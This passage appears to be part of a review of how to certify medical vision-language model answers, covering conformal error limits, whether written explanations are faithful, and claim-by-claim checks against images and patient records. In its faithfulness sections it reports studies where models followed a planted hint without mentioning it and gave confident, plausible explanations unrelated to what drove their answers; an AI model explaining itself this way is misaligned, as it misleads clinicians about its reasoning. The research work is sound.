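A hospital can use its labels in two ways. It can spend all of them on choosing a cut-off for an existing score, or it can use half to retrain the probe on local questions and half to choose the cut-off. With 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions, retraining raised BICR's pooled coverage from 6.8% to 37.6%. The single-model figures, again at a 20% limit, were:

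| Model | Accuracy on SLAKE | Best existing score | BICR, cut-off only | BICR, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 47.8% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 50.7% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 5.0% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 70% for InternVL3.5-14B is less impressive than it sounds because the model was wrong on only 28% of all questions, so the score did not have to remove many errors to meet a 20% limit. Out of 1,000 questions, a clinic could skip review of 700 answers, and the certificate would allow up to 140 of those to be wrong.

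It is sometimes better to use all the labels to set the cut-off than to use some for retraining. With 500 labelled questions, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 48.7% coverage when all of them were used to set the cut-off for BICR, but only 5.1% after retraining, because the half left for the cut-off was too small to certify much. At 250 labels or fewer, no pooled cut-off qualified on any dataset. PATH-VQA needed 2,500 labels, and even then retraining covered only 11.4% of the pooled answers.

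Few attempts succeeded under stricter error limits. At 10%, the main tests produced no pooled certificate, though InternVL3.5-14B reached 26.9% on SLAKE after retraining and Qwen3-VL-8B reached 21.6% with the cut-off alone. At 5%, none of 462 attempts succeeded, so a radiology department that would tolerate one wrong answer in 20 could not use any of these scores to skip review.

The labels also have to be independent; otherwise, the effective sample is smaller than the number of labels. Five models' answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues counted each question once. Counting the answers separately would have raised BICR's certified coverage on SLAKE from 6.0% to 26.9%, but the error rate on test questions would have been 20.9%, above the limit.

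Questions about the same scan raise a similar problem. SLAKE has only 180 images, with about 12 questions each, and its test images also appeared in the calibration half, so the main results apply to new questions about images already used for calibration. When the researchers counted each image once, none of the existing scores certified anything on SLAKE, while retrained BICR still covered 30.6%. A hospital that asks ten questions about each of 100 scans should not treat them as 1,000 independent cases.

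An expert has to supply reference answers for a hospital's own questions, which don't come with them as benchmark questions do. At two minutes each, 1,000 answers would take about 33 hours. A certificate also applies to only one model and one score, so the hospital has to start again with each new model version.

### What the retrained score learned

A confidence score can predict whether an answer is correct without measuring how the model read the image, because a classifier can learn which questions are easy from their wording alone. To check for this, Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a classifier that received only the question and its dataset category, with no image, answer or hidden states.

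On SLAKE, this text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.695 for the original BICR and 0.835 for the retrained version. It also beat the original BICR on the other two datasets. Much of the apparent benefit of retraining therefore came from learning which questions are easy. But the text-only classifier certified only 13.3% of SLAKE answers and none on the other datasets, so retrained BICR had learned something more about the most reliable answers. When the researchers also gave the classifier the original BICR score, its AUROC came close to that of retrained BICR, but it certified only 29.2% of SLAKE answers.

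The researchers also tested whether the scores fell when an answer did not depend on the image. Replacing the images with black ones turned 61% of right answers wrong, so the models did use the images overall. For 5,000 GMAI-MMBench questions, the researchers then swapped in three unrelated photographs and picked out the answers that never changed. These answers were 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the rest, so a well-calibrated score should have been that much lower on them.

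Only P(True) was significantly lower, by 1.4 points. None of the trained probes showed a significant drop before or after retraining, including BICR, whose training included blank images. The expected drop was small, and the P(True) result was no longer significant when the researchers added a fifth model that had only five unchanged answers. Still, a high score from one of these probes cannot replace removing or swapping the image.

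### Filtering the claims in a draft report

In *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) score each claim in a draft report separately and delete the low-scoring ones. Their method, ConfLVLM, is conformal, meaning it uses a labelled sample to set limits on error without assuming anything about how the model works.

The software splits a report into separate claims and scores how well each one matches the image, for example with BiomedCLIP, a smaller model trained to match medical images with text. A claim that contradicts the radiologist's report counts for three points, an implausible addition two, and a plausible but unsupported addition one. For each calibration report, the software finds the lowest cut-off score that, once lower-scoring claims are removed, keeps the report within a chosen points total. It ranks these cut-offs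 from lowest to highest and picks one for future reports. With 400 calibration reports and a target of 90%, it picks the 361st, because 401 × 0.9 rounds up to 361. On average, at least 90% of future reports should then stay within the chosen total, if they resemble the calibration reports.

On 500 chest X-rays, the method met its targets for reports from MAIRA-2, a radiology model, but it deleted text to do so. An empty report has no errors, so the software can always meet the target by deleting everything. When Li and colleagues allowed a total of three points instead of zero, the share of empty reports fell by more than half, but three points is enough for one outright contradiction. The score also ignores omissions, so deleting a correct sentence about a pneumothorax does not make a report's score worse.

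Better scores would let the filter keep more text. *IntroConformal* (2026) uses only signals from the VLM. One of these signals met the error target across several models but separated true claims from false ones only modestly well, so the filter withheld a lot of text.

Any such guarantee also depends on who or what decides whether a claim is correct. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare claims with the radiologist's report. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists judged 970 generated reports against the images and found 39% clinically acceptable. They also rejected 30 of the 97 original human reports, which automatic methods treat as correct.

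Earlier conformal studies used an automatic measure based on the labelling program CheXbert, but it had no positive correlation with the radiologists' verdicts (−0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.09). GREEN, a measure designed to give more weight to clinically important errors, had a correlation of 0.70.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues then tested methods that offer the clinician several drafts and are designed to give a 70% chance that at least one is acceptable. They set the cut-offs with CheXbert and checked the results against the radiologists' judgments. One method met the target but returned nearly all of the ten available drafts. The other returned about five and fell slightly short, at 67% to 68%. With the second method, a radiologist would have to read about five drafts, and about a third of the time none would be acceptable.

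### When patients or scanners change

A certificate assumes that future questions come from the same mix as the labelled ones. Suppose that, of the 200 accepted answers in the earlier example, 150 were about routine scans, with 9 errors, and 50 were about difficult ones, with 15. The error rate was 12% overall but 30% for the difficult scans. If referrals change and three-quarters of the accepted answers are about difficult scans, the overall rate rises to 24%, even though the model is no worse at either kind. A new scanner could raise the overall rate even more by increasing the error rate within each group or by raising the scores of wrong answers.

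Such changes affect some scores more than others. Byun and colleagues found that their correction worked about as well when they fitted it on one of their three datasets and used it on another. But the AUROC of Senoglu and colleagues' fine-tuned confidence score fell from 0.93 on the familiar dataset to 0.51 on the hardest new one. These are comparisons between benchmarks, so they give only a rough idea of what would happen if a hospital replaced a scanner.

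Khanmohammadi and colleagues advise repeating the labelling and certification after a change in scanner, case mix or style of question. For gradual changes, Angelopoulos and Bates describe recalculating the cut-off from a moving window of recent results. In their temperature-prediction example, the method recovered quickly after a sudden shift, though without a formal guarantee. But a hospital would have to pay an expert to check each answer, whereas the true temperature is known the next day at no cost.

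Small audits are also slow to reveal a problem. Suppose the error rate among accepted answers has risen to 24% and the hospital checks 50 of them. It would need to find at least 16 errors to conclude, at the usual 5% level, that the rate is above 20%. At a true rate of 24%, only about one audit in eight would find that many.

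## Does a written explanation show that the answer is right?

A confidence score may give a clinician reason to doubt an answer, but it doesn't show which part to doubt. A written explanation is more specific, because it lists the findings and steps that supposedly led to the answer. But it comes from the same model, and physicians who graded such explanations found that the model had misread the image in many cases where its answer was right. Models have also changed their answers because of a hint without mentioning the hint in the explanation.

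### Correct, plausible, faithful

An explanation is medically correct if its statements about the patient and about medicine are true. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reports what actually determined the model's answer. An explanation can fail on any one of these and hold up on the other two:

- **Incorrect only.** A model answers "pneumonia" because of a white patch on the film, and its explanation names that patch as infected lung. The patch is a collapsed segment.
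- **Implausible only.** A model diagnoses a heart attack in the back wall of the heart because part of the ECG trace is lowered in the leads over the front of the chest. This is a recognised sign, but a reader who expects a raised trace may reject it.
- **Unfaithful only.** In the earlier pneumonia case, the notes alone were enough to produce the right diagnosis. An explanation that cited a real patch in the right lower lobe would be correct and convincing, but the patch did not determine the answer.

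Plausibility is the easiest of the three to judge and the least informative. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and a convincing explanation comes with 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Of the 88 answers with convincing explanations, 16 (18%) are wrong, barely below the 20% error rate for all answers.

A model can choose the right answer and still explain it incorrectly. In an example from *InfiMed2* (2026), one version of a medical VLM chose the right option but wrongly gave a functional vitamin B12 deficiency as the cause and described two drugs as inhibitors of the same enzyme.

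### How a model can explain an answer it reached another way

When a model answers first and explains afterwards, it writes the explanation with the answer already in its input. Training makes it more likely to write the words that usually follow such an answer. After "pneumonia", for example, those words describe a patch of infected lung. The usual training objective does not check whether the explanation matches the computation that produced the answer.

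When a model is asked to write its reasoning before its answer, a method known as chain-of-thought prompting, the reasoning can influence the answer. But the image, the question and the case history are still in the input, so the answer can depend on them directly, regardless of the written reasoning.

Models can also write plausible reasoning for an answer they have already been given. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) used a model to write examples of step-by-step reasoning about where a finding lies in a series of medical images. The model received the images, the question and a box around the correct region. A medical expert accepted 1,965 of the 2,000 texts (98.25%). They may be good training material, but they don't record how anyone found the region.

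A description of the image is therefore weak evidence that the answer depends on the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) looked at responses in which medical VLMs made claims about what an image showed. For the model with the highest rate, 61% of those responses gave an answer that stayed the same whatever the image contained. Some of these answers may have matched by chance, as in the blank-image tests.

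Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, measured how much answers and explanations draw on each type of input. They gave every piece of text and image a Shapley value, which is its average effect on the probability of the output when software adds it to different combinations of the other pieces. The share due to text is

Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

where Φ_T is the sum of the absolute values for the text and Φ_I is the same sum for the image. On questions about everyday photographs, text accounted for 85% to 97% of the answers from four open-weight VLMs. Across the tests, its share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower when the models explained their answers, and the drop was larger when they reasoned before answering.

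So these models drew more on the image when explaining an answer than when giving it. Some of that shift is natural, because an explanation has to name visible things. But Parcalabescu and Frank also measured how closely the individual pieces of input that mattered for the answer matched those that mattered for the explanation, on a scale from −1 (opposite patterns) to 1 (identical). On multiple-choice tests, the three older models had negative scores, while the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, had positive ones. All four are small models from 2023 and 2024, so current medical VLMs may behave differently.

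### What physicians found when they graded explanations

The best-known early study to grade a model's explanations is *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave GPT-4V 207 image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked it to describe the image, recall relevant knowledge and then reason to an answer. It got 81.6% right, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference material. Nine physicians then graded each part of its explanations against the journal's own.

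GPT-4V gave 169 right answers, and 60 of them (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one part of the explanation. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the 169, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause. Some flaws may have been minor, since graders could mark a part "partially correct" for missing small details. Only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. A second physician graded 34 of the questions, and the two agreed only moderately about the image descriptions.

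ECGs gave worse results. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge from ECG images whether a patient was having a heart attack, and to name the abnormal leads. Two clinicians graded a sample of the explanations and settled their disagreements by consensus:

| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Completely incorrect |
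|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (40 explanations) | 5.0% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (37 explanations) | 32.4% | 13.5% | 54.1% |

The researchers deliberately chose about half of the sample from wrong answers, so these percentages do not estimate how often the models' explanations are wrong in general. But some right answers also had flawed explanations. GPT-4o had 20 right answers in the sample and two fully correct explanations, so at least 18 of its right answers came with an explanation that was partly or completely wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least 8 of 20 right answers did.

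Newer systems still make this kind of mistake. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases chosen to be difficult. An orthopaedic surgeon graded all 224 responses, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. On multiple-choice cases, a response passed only if it chose the right option, read the image correctly and gave sound reasoning.

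One case paired an image with a misleading history. All seven systems chose the right option, but three failed because they had misread the image. The pass rate was therefore 57%, whereas scoring only the chosen options would have given 100%. Across all 32 cases, the systems passed 21% of the time, and they never expressed uncertainty or declined to answer in a case they failed. The 21% is a poor guide to performance in routine work, because the cases were so hard and no physicians took the same test. But a fluent, confident explanation was not a sign that a response was good.

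In *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), two medical experts checked 202 reasoning steps from 50 cases and found errors in 44 (21.8%). About three-quarters of these errors were misreadings of the images. If each case had four steps and errors were independent, only 37% of explanations would be error-free. Errors probably cluster, so the real share of error-free explanations may be higher.

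These graders judged whether the explanations were correct. They could not tell from the text whether an explanation was faithful, which takes an experiment.

### Removing what the explanation cites

A researcher can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing or removing something it cites and asking the question again. If the explanation cites a heart murmur as the reason for a diagnosis, deleting the murmur from the case history should affect the diagnosis.

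Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, applied this test to six language models and 150 written questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and computed

number of deletions that changed the answer / number of concepts cited

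In one example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, a feature of DiGeorge syndrome, and cited five concepts. Deleting the facial features did not change its answer, but deleting the heart defect did. Three of the five deletions changed the answer, for a score of 0.60.

Across the six models, deleting a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. The average score was 0.212 for right answers and 0.398 for wrong ones, and it was lower when a model answered more consistently. Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then justify them with reasons that did not affect the answer.

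Redundant clues could produce the same result. Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" whenever a patient has at least two of fever, cough and crackles. If a patient has all three, deleting any one leaves the answer unchanged, so the score is zero even though an explanation citing all three would be faithful. Easy questions tend to contain several clues to the same answer, which may be partly why right answers scored lower.

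Random variation also raises the score, because a model that often changes its answer will sometimes change it after a deletion that had no effect. When the researchers repeated the questions without deletions, OpenBioLLM-8B departed from its most common answer in about 27% of runs, and after deletions its answer changed 28% of the time. If the researchers sampled both sets of runs the same way, those deletions may have had almost no effect. For MedGemma-27B the figures were 4% and 23%, so the deletions did matter. Wrong answers are usually less stable, so random variation could also partly explain their higher scores.

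In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 100 written exam questions. The models quoted the part of the question that supported each step, and the researchers blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these changes altered the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that blanking out single steps cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one whose content appears elsewhere.

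### Adding a hint

In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues avoided that problem by adding a cause of their own, a hint in the prompt that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option on 74% of the questions, Claude on 80% and Gemini on 85%. Without hints, their accuracy had been 86% to 92%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

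This is better evidence of unfaithful explanations than the deletion tests, because the researchers knew what had changed most of the answers. The software that searched for mentions of the hint may have missed subtle ones, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. A referral note that suggests a diagnosis could also act as a hint, and the explanation might then list only findings that fit the suggestion.

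### Editing the reasoning or the image

Written reasoning sometimes determines the answer. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, had two medical VLMs reason about radiology images and then changed one finding in the text, for example from an enlarged heart to a normal one. They put the edited reasoning back as if each model had just written it and let the model complete the answer. When the edit should have changed the answer, LLaVA-Med's answer changed to match the edit in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma's in 61.6%. Rewording the text without changing any findings altered at most 3.3% of answers.

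The result depended on how the models received the edited text. When the researchers presented it as outside evidence instead, LLaVA-Med followed it in only 33.3% of cases and MedGemma in 55.9%. LLaVA-Med's reasoning also averaged 11 words, so editing a line such as "the heart appears to be enlarged" could amount to changing the answer itself.

Swapping left and right in the reasoning had the least effect on the answers. LLaVA-Med's answer changed to match in 5 of 29 cases and MedGemma's in 18 of 38. The samples are small, but an explanation that names the correct side does not guarantee that the answer does too.

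An answer that follows the written reasoning can also be wrong, because the reasoning may misdescribe the image. Testing whether the explanation reflects the image requires editing the image. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* describes software that picks out the visual features an explanation mentions, alters them in the image and checks whether the new answer and explanation are consistent with the change.

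If a model reports a suspicious nodule and its answer changes when the nodule is erased from the image, the model may be responding to the missing nodule or to a smudge left by the editing. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses this with control edits, including one at a random site and one in a ring around the original site, and with natural images that have no lesion. The nodule affects the answer if erasing it changes the answer more often than the control edits do. Heatmaps do not replace such tests, since *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) found that they did not track which parts of the image determined the answer.

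Tests that edit the input can also give contradictory results. Parcalabescu and Frank note that different tests of the same models on the same data have given faithfulness scores from 0% to 100%. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

### Do better answers bring better explanations?

Asking a model to reason in writing can still improve its answer. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, compared 11 models on seven tasks and found that step-by-step reasoning reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. They define a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content, so this is evidence that the models' output became more accurate. The 86.4% figure doesn't measure how large the reductions were.

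Other results are less favourable. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) found that models built for explicit reasoning hallucinated slightly more often than other models (68.7% compared with 64.7%). Because these were different models, something other than reasoning may explain the gap. But Eryılmaz and colleagues compared prompts within the same models and also found no reliable benefit. In Parcalabescu and Frank's tests on everyday images, three of the four VLMs were significantly less accurate when they reasoned before answering.

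When writing out the steps improves accuracy, the text is probably influencing some of the answers, which counts in favour of these explanations. Bhowal and Mahanta's edits support this. But the improvement could also come from the extra computation of a longer output. To distinguish the two causes, some tests replace the reasoning with meaningless filler and check whether the answer changes.

Even reasoning that affects the answer can be incomplete, as the hint experiment showed, or pass a mistake on to the answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* reports that further training improved VLMs' scores on visual reasoning benchmarks, but misleading captions and incorrect reasoning still caused substantial drops in performance. A more accurate model is more likely to get the next answer right, but its explanation may still be unfaithful or describe the image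 incorrectly.

### Using an explanation to find errors

An explanation is most useful when it names something a person can look for. If a model diagnoses a heart attack because the ECG trace is raised in leads V2 to V4, a clinician can look at those leads. If the trace is not raised there, the stated reason is false and the answer needs other support. If it is raised, the clinician must still consider other causes, such as inflammation around the heart. This check works whether or not the explanation is faithful, because it tests the claim against the patient's ECG.

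An explanation such as "changes consistent with infection" gives the clinician little to check, so the model should be prompted for the location, side and size of each finding. Lee and colleagues similarly asked for the abnormal leads and the change in each. Bhowal and Mahanta found that the side given in the answer can differ from the side given in the explanation, so both need checking.

Looking up the findings a model lists will not reveal any it missed. On one ClinEdge film with two fractures, a system reported the broken thigh bone but not the broken kneecap.

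When the explanation misdescribes the image, the clinician can correct the finding and ask again in a new chat. In *Medical thinking with multiple images*, accuracy improved substantially when models received expert-written descriptions of the images. But the new answer depends on the clinician's reading, so it cannot independently confirm that reading. In one version of Bhowal and Mahanta's experiment, the models followed edited findings even more often when a plain grey picture replaced the scan, so a mistaken correction could easily produce a matching wrong answer.

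## What do the image and the patient's record confirm?

A clinician who looks at the film for a finding the model cited is checking the model's answer against outside evidence. Software can make similar checks against the image or the notes and results in the patient's record. In tests, these checks removed many invented findings from draft reports, but they also removed real ones. Some systems described as comparing an answer with other evidence actually reuse the model's own answers or a report that a radiologist has already written.

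### How much a second piece of evidence adds

Bayes' rule gives the benefit of triangulation, that is, of comparing an answer with independent evidence:

odds after a result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The likelihood ratio is how often the result occurs in patients with the finding, divided by how often it occurs in patients without it.

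Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a pleural effusion, so the odds are 1 to 9. A VLM flags an effusion in 60% of the patients who have one and 10% of those who don't, a likelihood ratio of 6. A flag therefore raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The clinician then examines the chest with ultrasound, which in this example is positive in 80% of patients with an effusion and 8% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 10. A positive scan raises the odds to 60 to 9, a probability of about 87%.

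Running the VLM again would add very little, because the model tends to repeat its answer whether it was right or wrong. If it repeats 95% of its true reports of effusion and 90% of its false ones, the ratio for the second run is only 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, and the probability rises from 40% to 41%. Multiplying by 6 a second time, as if the two runs were independent, would wrongly give 80%.

Multiplying the two original ratios is valid only if the results are conditionally independent:

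P(E₂ | D, E₁) = P(E₂ | D)

where D means that the finding is present, E₁ is the first result and E₂ is the second. The same must hold when the finding is absent. In words, among patients without an effusion, the ultrasound must be no more likely to give a false alarm just because the VLM did. Suppose thickened pleura sometimes misleads both, so that the ultrasound is wrongly positive in 20% of the patients the VLM had wrongly flagged. Its ratio then drops from 10 to 4.

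| Second result, after the VLM reports an effusion | Likelihood ratio | Probability of effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Same VLM reports it again | 1.06 | 41% |
| Ultrasound positive, some errors in common | 4 | 73% |
| Ultrasound positive, independent errors | 10 | 87% |
| Ultrasound negative, independent errors | 0.22 | 13% |

### Testing a report claim by claim

A sentence such as "moderate right effusion, no pneumothorax" contains four claims: there is an effusion, it is on the right, it is moderate, and there is no pneumothorax. Checking software therefore splits the report into single claims. It may then link each claim to a region of the image, a step known as phrase grounding, and test whether the finding is there.

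Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, trained a separate network to do this. They took findings from radiologists' reports and used software to make false versions of each. The software turned "edema" into "no edema", moved the finding to a place where it had occurred in another patient, or replaced it with a finding the report did not mention. This produced more than 27 million synthetic examples. Given an image and a claim, the trained network predicts whether the claim is real and draws a box where the finding should be. Other software compares that box with the location given in the draft.

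The network classified 90% to 94% of claims correctly on four datasets, but these figures overstate its ability because false claims heavily outnumbered real ones. One dataset, MS-CXR, had 24,338 synthetic claims and 2,247 real ones. If the test portion kept that mix, calling every claim false would have scored about 92%, compared with the network's 94%. On another dataset, VinDr-CXR, the same approach would have scored 73%, compared with the network's 90%, so there the network had clearly learned to do more than reject every claim.

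Its boxes were only roughly right, with intersection over union (IoU) averaging between 0.49 and 0.57. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size score 0.5 if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. That is accurate enough to tell the left lung from the right, but perhaps not to tell one rib from the next.

Mahmood and colleagues also report a concordance of 0.997 between the network's error scores and scores calculated from the reference findings. But each score was an average over all the reports from one report generator, so mistakes on individual claims could cancel out. The figure therefore supports using the network to compare generators, but doesn't establish that a clinician can rely on a single verdict. The network also doesn't check severity or look for omitted findings.

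This check is more independent than asking the report model to verify itself, because it uses a different network with different training. The separation isn't complete, since Mahmood and colleagues cite the same earlier work for both the network's image encoder and CheXRepair, one of the seven report generators they tested.

### Removing claims that fail the check

In *CheXPoT*, Guo, Ansari and Youssef (2026) also rewrote the reports. Their software splits a draft into claims. A separate image classifier, DenseNet-121, estimates whether each of 14 labels applies to the X-ray and marks the point on the image most relevant to each. Without seeing the classifier's results, a language model then writes a short program to compare them with the claims. After the program runs, another language model corrects the draft. The process took about nine seconds and cost less than a cent per report.

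For reports MedGemma wrote on 4,145 images, precision (the share of reported labels that were right) rose from 19.2% to 46.8%. Much of that gain came from the label "no finding", which made up more than half of the positive reference labels. The published figures imply that, without this label, precision rose from about 15% to 22% and recall (the share of true labels that the reports mentioned) fell from about 46% to 34%.

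The loss was larger for some serious findings. The precision and recall for each label imply roughly these counts:

| Finding | Correct reports before | Correct reports after | False reports before | False reports after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 32 | 15 | 344 | 28 |
| Pleural effusion | 196 | 99 | 917 | 164 |
| Enlarged heart | 100 | 66 | 720 | 218 |

A report of pneumothorax that passed the check was much stronger evidence than an unchecked one, with a likelihood ratio of about 21 compared with 4. But the corrected reports mentioned pneumothorax for only 15 of the 101 patients who had it. A department would do better to show radiologists the disputed claims than to let software delete them, especially when a missed finding could be dangerous.

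The classifier has no label for many findings, but the gap was small in these reports, where MedGemma mentioned chronic lung disease 48 times and scoliosis eight times. A bigger concern is that the same labelling program, CheXbert, produced the classifier's training labels, the reference labels and the labels for the generated reports. If CheXbert consistently mislabels a phrase, the classifier may learn the mistake and the evaluation will count it as correct.

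### Evidence that comes from the same model

*Multi-Modal Explainable Medical AI Assistant for Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes XMedGPT, a VLM that marks the parts of the image its text refers to and rates the reliability of each sentence. Its boxes for 141 anatomical regions had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.703. On images from a hospital outside the training data, IoU for lesions was 0.431, and performance dropped sharply on pulmonary embolism, where the target is a small clot.

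The boxes show a clinician where to look. But a box around the right lung does not confirm that the lung contains a mass, and the same model generated both the sentence and the box.

The software rates a sentence by turning it into up to five yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a mass in the right lung?", which XMedGPT answers from the image. It then uses entropy to measure how consistently the answers match the sentence. On 200 chest X-ray reports, the AUROC was 0.676 with one question and 0.764 with five. This is useful, but like repeated sampling, it cannot detect a misreading that the model repeats in every answer.

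The published entropy formula is symmetrical, so five answers that all contradict the sentence can give the same score as five that all support it. A working system would also have to check whether the answers support or contradict the sentence.

*Towards Responsible Multimodal Medical Reasoning via Context-Aligned Vision-Language Models* (Khan, Chhabriya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that seeks agreement between several kinds of evidence before giving a conclusion. It gives a small VLM the X-ray, statistics about the image's brightness and texture, a summary of where another network focused, and the radiologist's report. In the main test, AUROC rose from 0.918 to 0.925.

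Nearly all of that performance came from the radiologist's report. A simple classifier that used only the report text scored 0.918, while the brightness and texture statistics scored 0.555 and the attention summary 0.519, both close to chance. Adding the report to the image also reduced invented findings, from an average of 1.14 hallucinated keywords per study to 0.25. Adding the other signals as well did not reduce them further (0.28).

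A radiologist's reading is good evidence, and it is independent of the VLM if the radiologist has not seen the model's draft. But once the VLM has received the radiologist's report as input, its agreement with that report adds no evidence, as with the notes in the pneumonia case. In the paper's worked examples, the reference answer also came from the report that the system received as input. A clinician who needs help with an unread X-ray has no such report to provide.

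### Which mismatches models notice

When a VLM acts as the checker, its ability to spot a false claim depends on what is false about it. Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M2-Verify*, took claims from medical papers, along with the figures and captions that supported them, and altered the claims in seven ways. This table gives the share of altered claims that two open-weight models correctly rejected:

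| Change | Example | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal | "No evidence of" becomes "evidence of" | 85.8% | 60.0% |
| Certainty | "Suspicious for" becomes "diagnostic of" | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Number | A 2 cm tumour becomes 4 cm | 79.0% | 37.7% |
| Description | Significant edema becomes minimal | 74.8% | 35.3% |
| Diagnosis | Cancer becomes infection | 74.8% | 37.4% |
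| Location | Thalamus becomes basal ganglia | 61.6% | 20.5% |
| Comparison | A greater than B becomes B greater than A | 48.2% | 21.4% |

Qwen accepted more than half of the reversed comparisons and 38% of the claims that named a neighbouring structure. Such errors matter when a report compares today's scan with an earlier one or gives a surgeon the location of a lesion. The certainty figures are less reliable, because every model's score in that category was a multiple of one-sixth and may come from as few as six claims.

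InternVL3 scored 76.8% on all medical claims, true and false, while Qwen scored 71.3%. InternVL3 scored higher because it accepted most claims and most were true, but it also let through far more errors than Qwen. A hospital that chose its checker by overall accuracy would still have picked InternVL3.

Spotting a false claim also doesn't prove that a model examined the image. When Qwen had the caption but not the figure, its overall score fell only from 71.3% to 71.0%. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 77.5% to 56.5%, so it relied on the image much more. The task is hard for people too. Two experts judging the same medical claim without seeing the reference label agreed only 65.4% of the time, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be disputable.

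### Measurements

A measurement can settle some claims more directly than a second opinion. For example, the cardiothoracic ratio is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. If the heart measures 15 cm and the chest 28 cm, the ratio is 0.54, above the usual cut-off of 0.5 for an enlarged heart. A draft report that lists this heart as normal in size should be rechecked.

*X-Ragent* (2026) describes software that outlines the anatomy and applies fixed rules to the outlines to calculate this ratio, the asymmetry between the lungs and any sideways shift within the chest. The software reports these measurements only if the X-ray beam passed from the patient's back to the front, the standard view for which the rules were designed. In a portable film taken from the front, the heart is farther from the detector and looks larger, so the same cut-off would flag some normal hearts as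 enlarged. A missing measurement therefore means only that the evidence is unavailable, and the heart may still be abnormal.

The outline can be wrong, but software that measures pixels is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a model that has learned what reports usually contain. X-Ragent gives its model the measurements before the model answers, which may improve the answer but means the measurements can no longer serve as an independent check on it. A clinic that wants such a check should get the model's answer first and then compare it with the measurements.

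Laboratory values and earlier scans can also confirm or refute a model's claims. If a model calls a lung nodule new, a scan from two years ago that shows it at the same size refutes the claim.

### Checking text against the record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks generated text against a patient's electronic health record. A language model splits the text into statements and the patient's notes into facts. For each statement, a search tool retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best versions. The language model then labels the statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed" and explains why.

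In one example, a generated summary of a hospital stay stated that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, they had intubated the patient for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the statement "not supported". A clinician who knew that the patient had septic shock could easily have accepted the summary's explanation.

The researchers tested VeriFact on summaries for 100 intensive care patients. At least three clinicians labelled each statement, and a majority vote or discussion settled the reference label. In the 2025 preprint, VeriFact matched the reference label on 92.7% of sentences in summaries written by a language model. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives 93.2% for the version published in *NEJM AI*. The highest agreement between individual clinicians was 88.5%.

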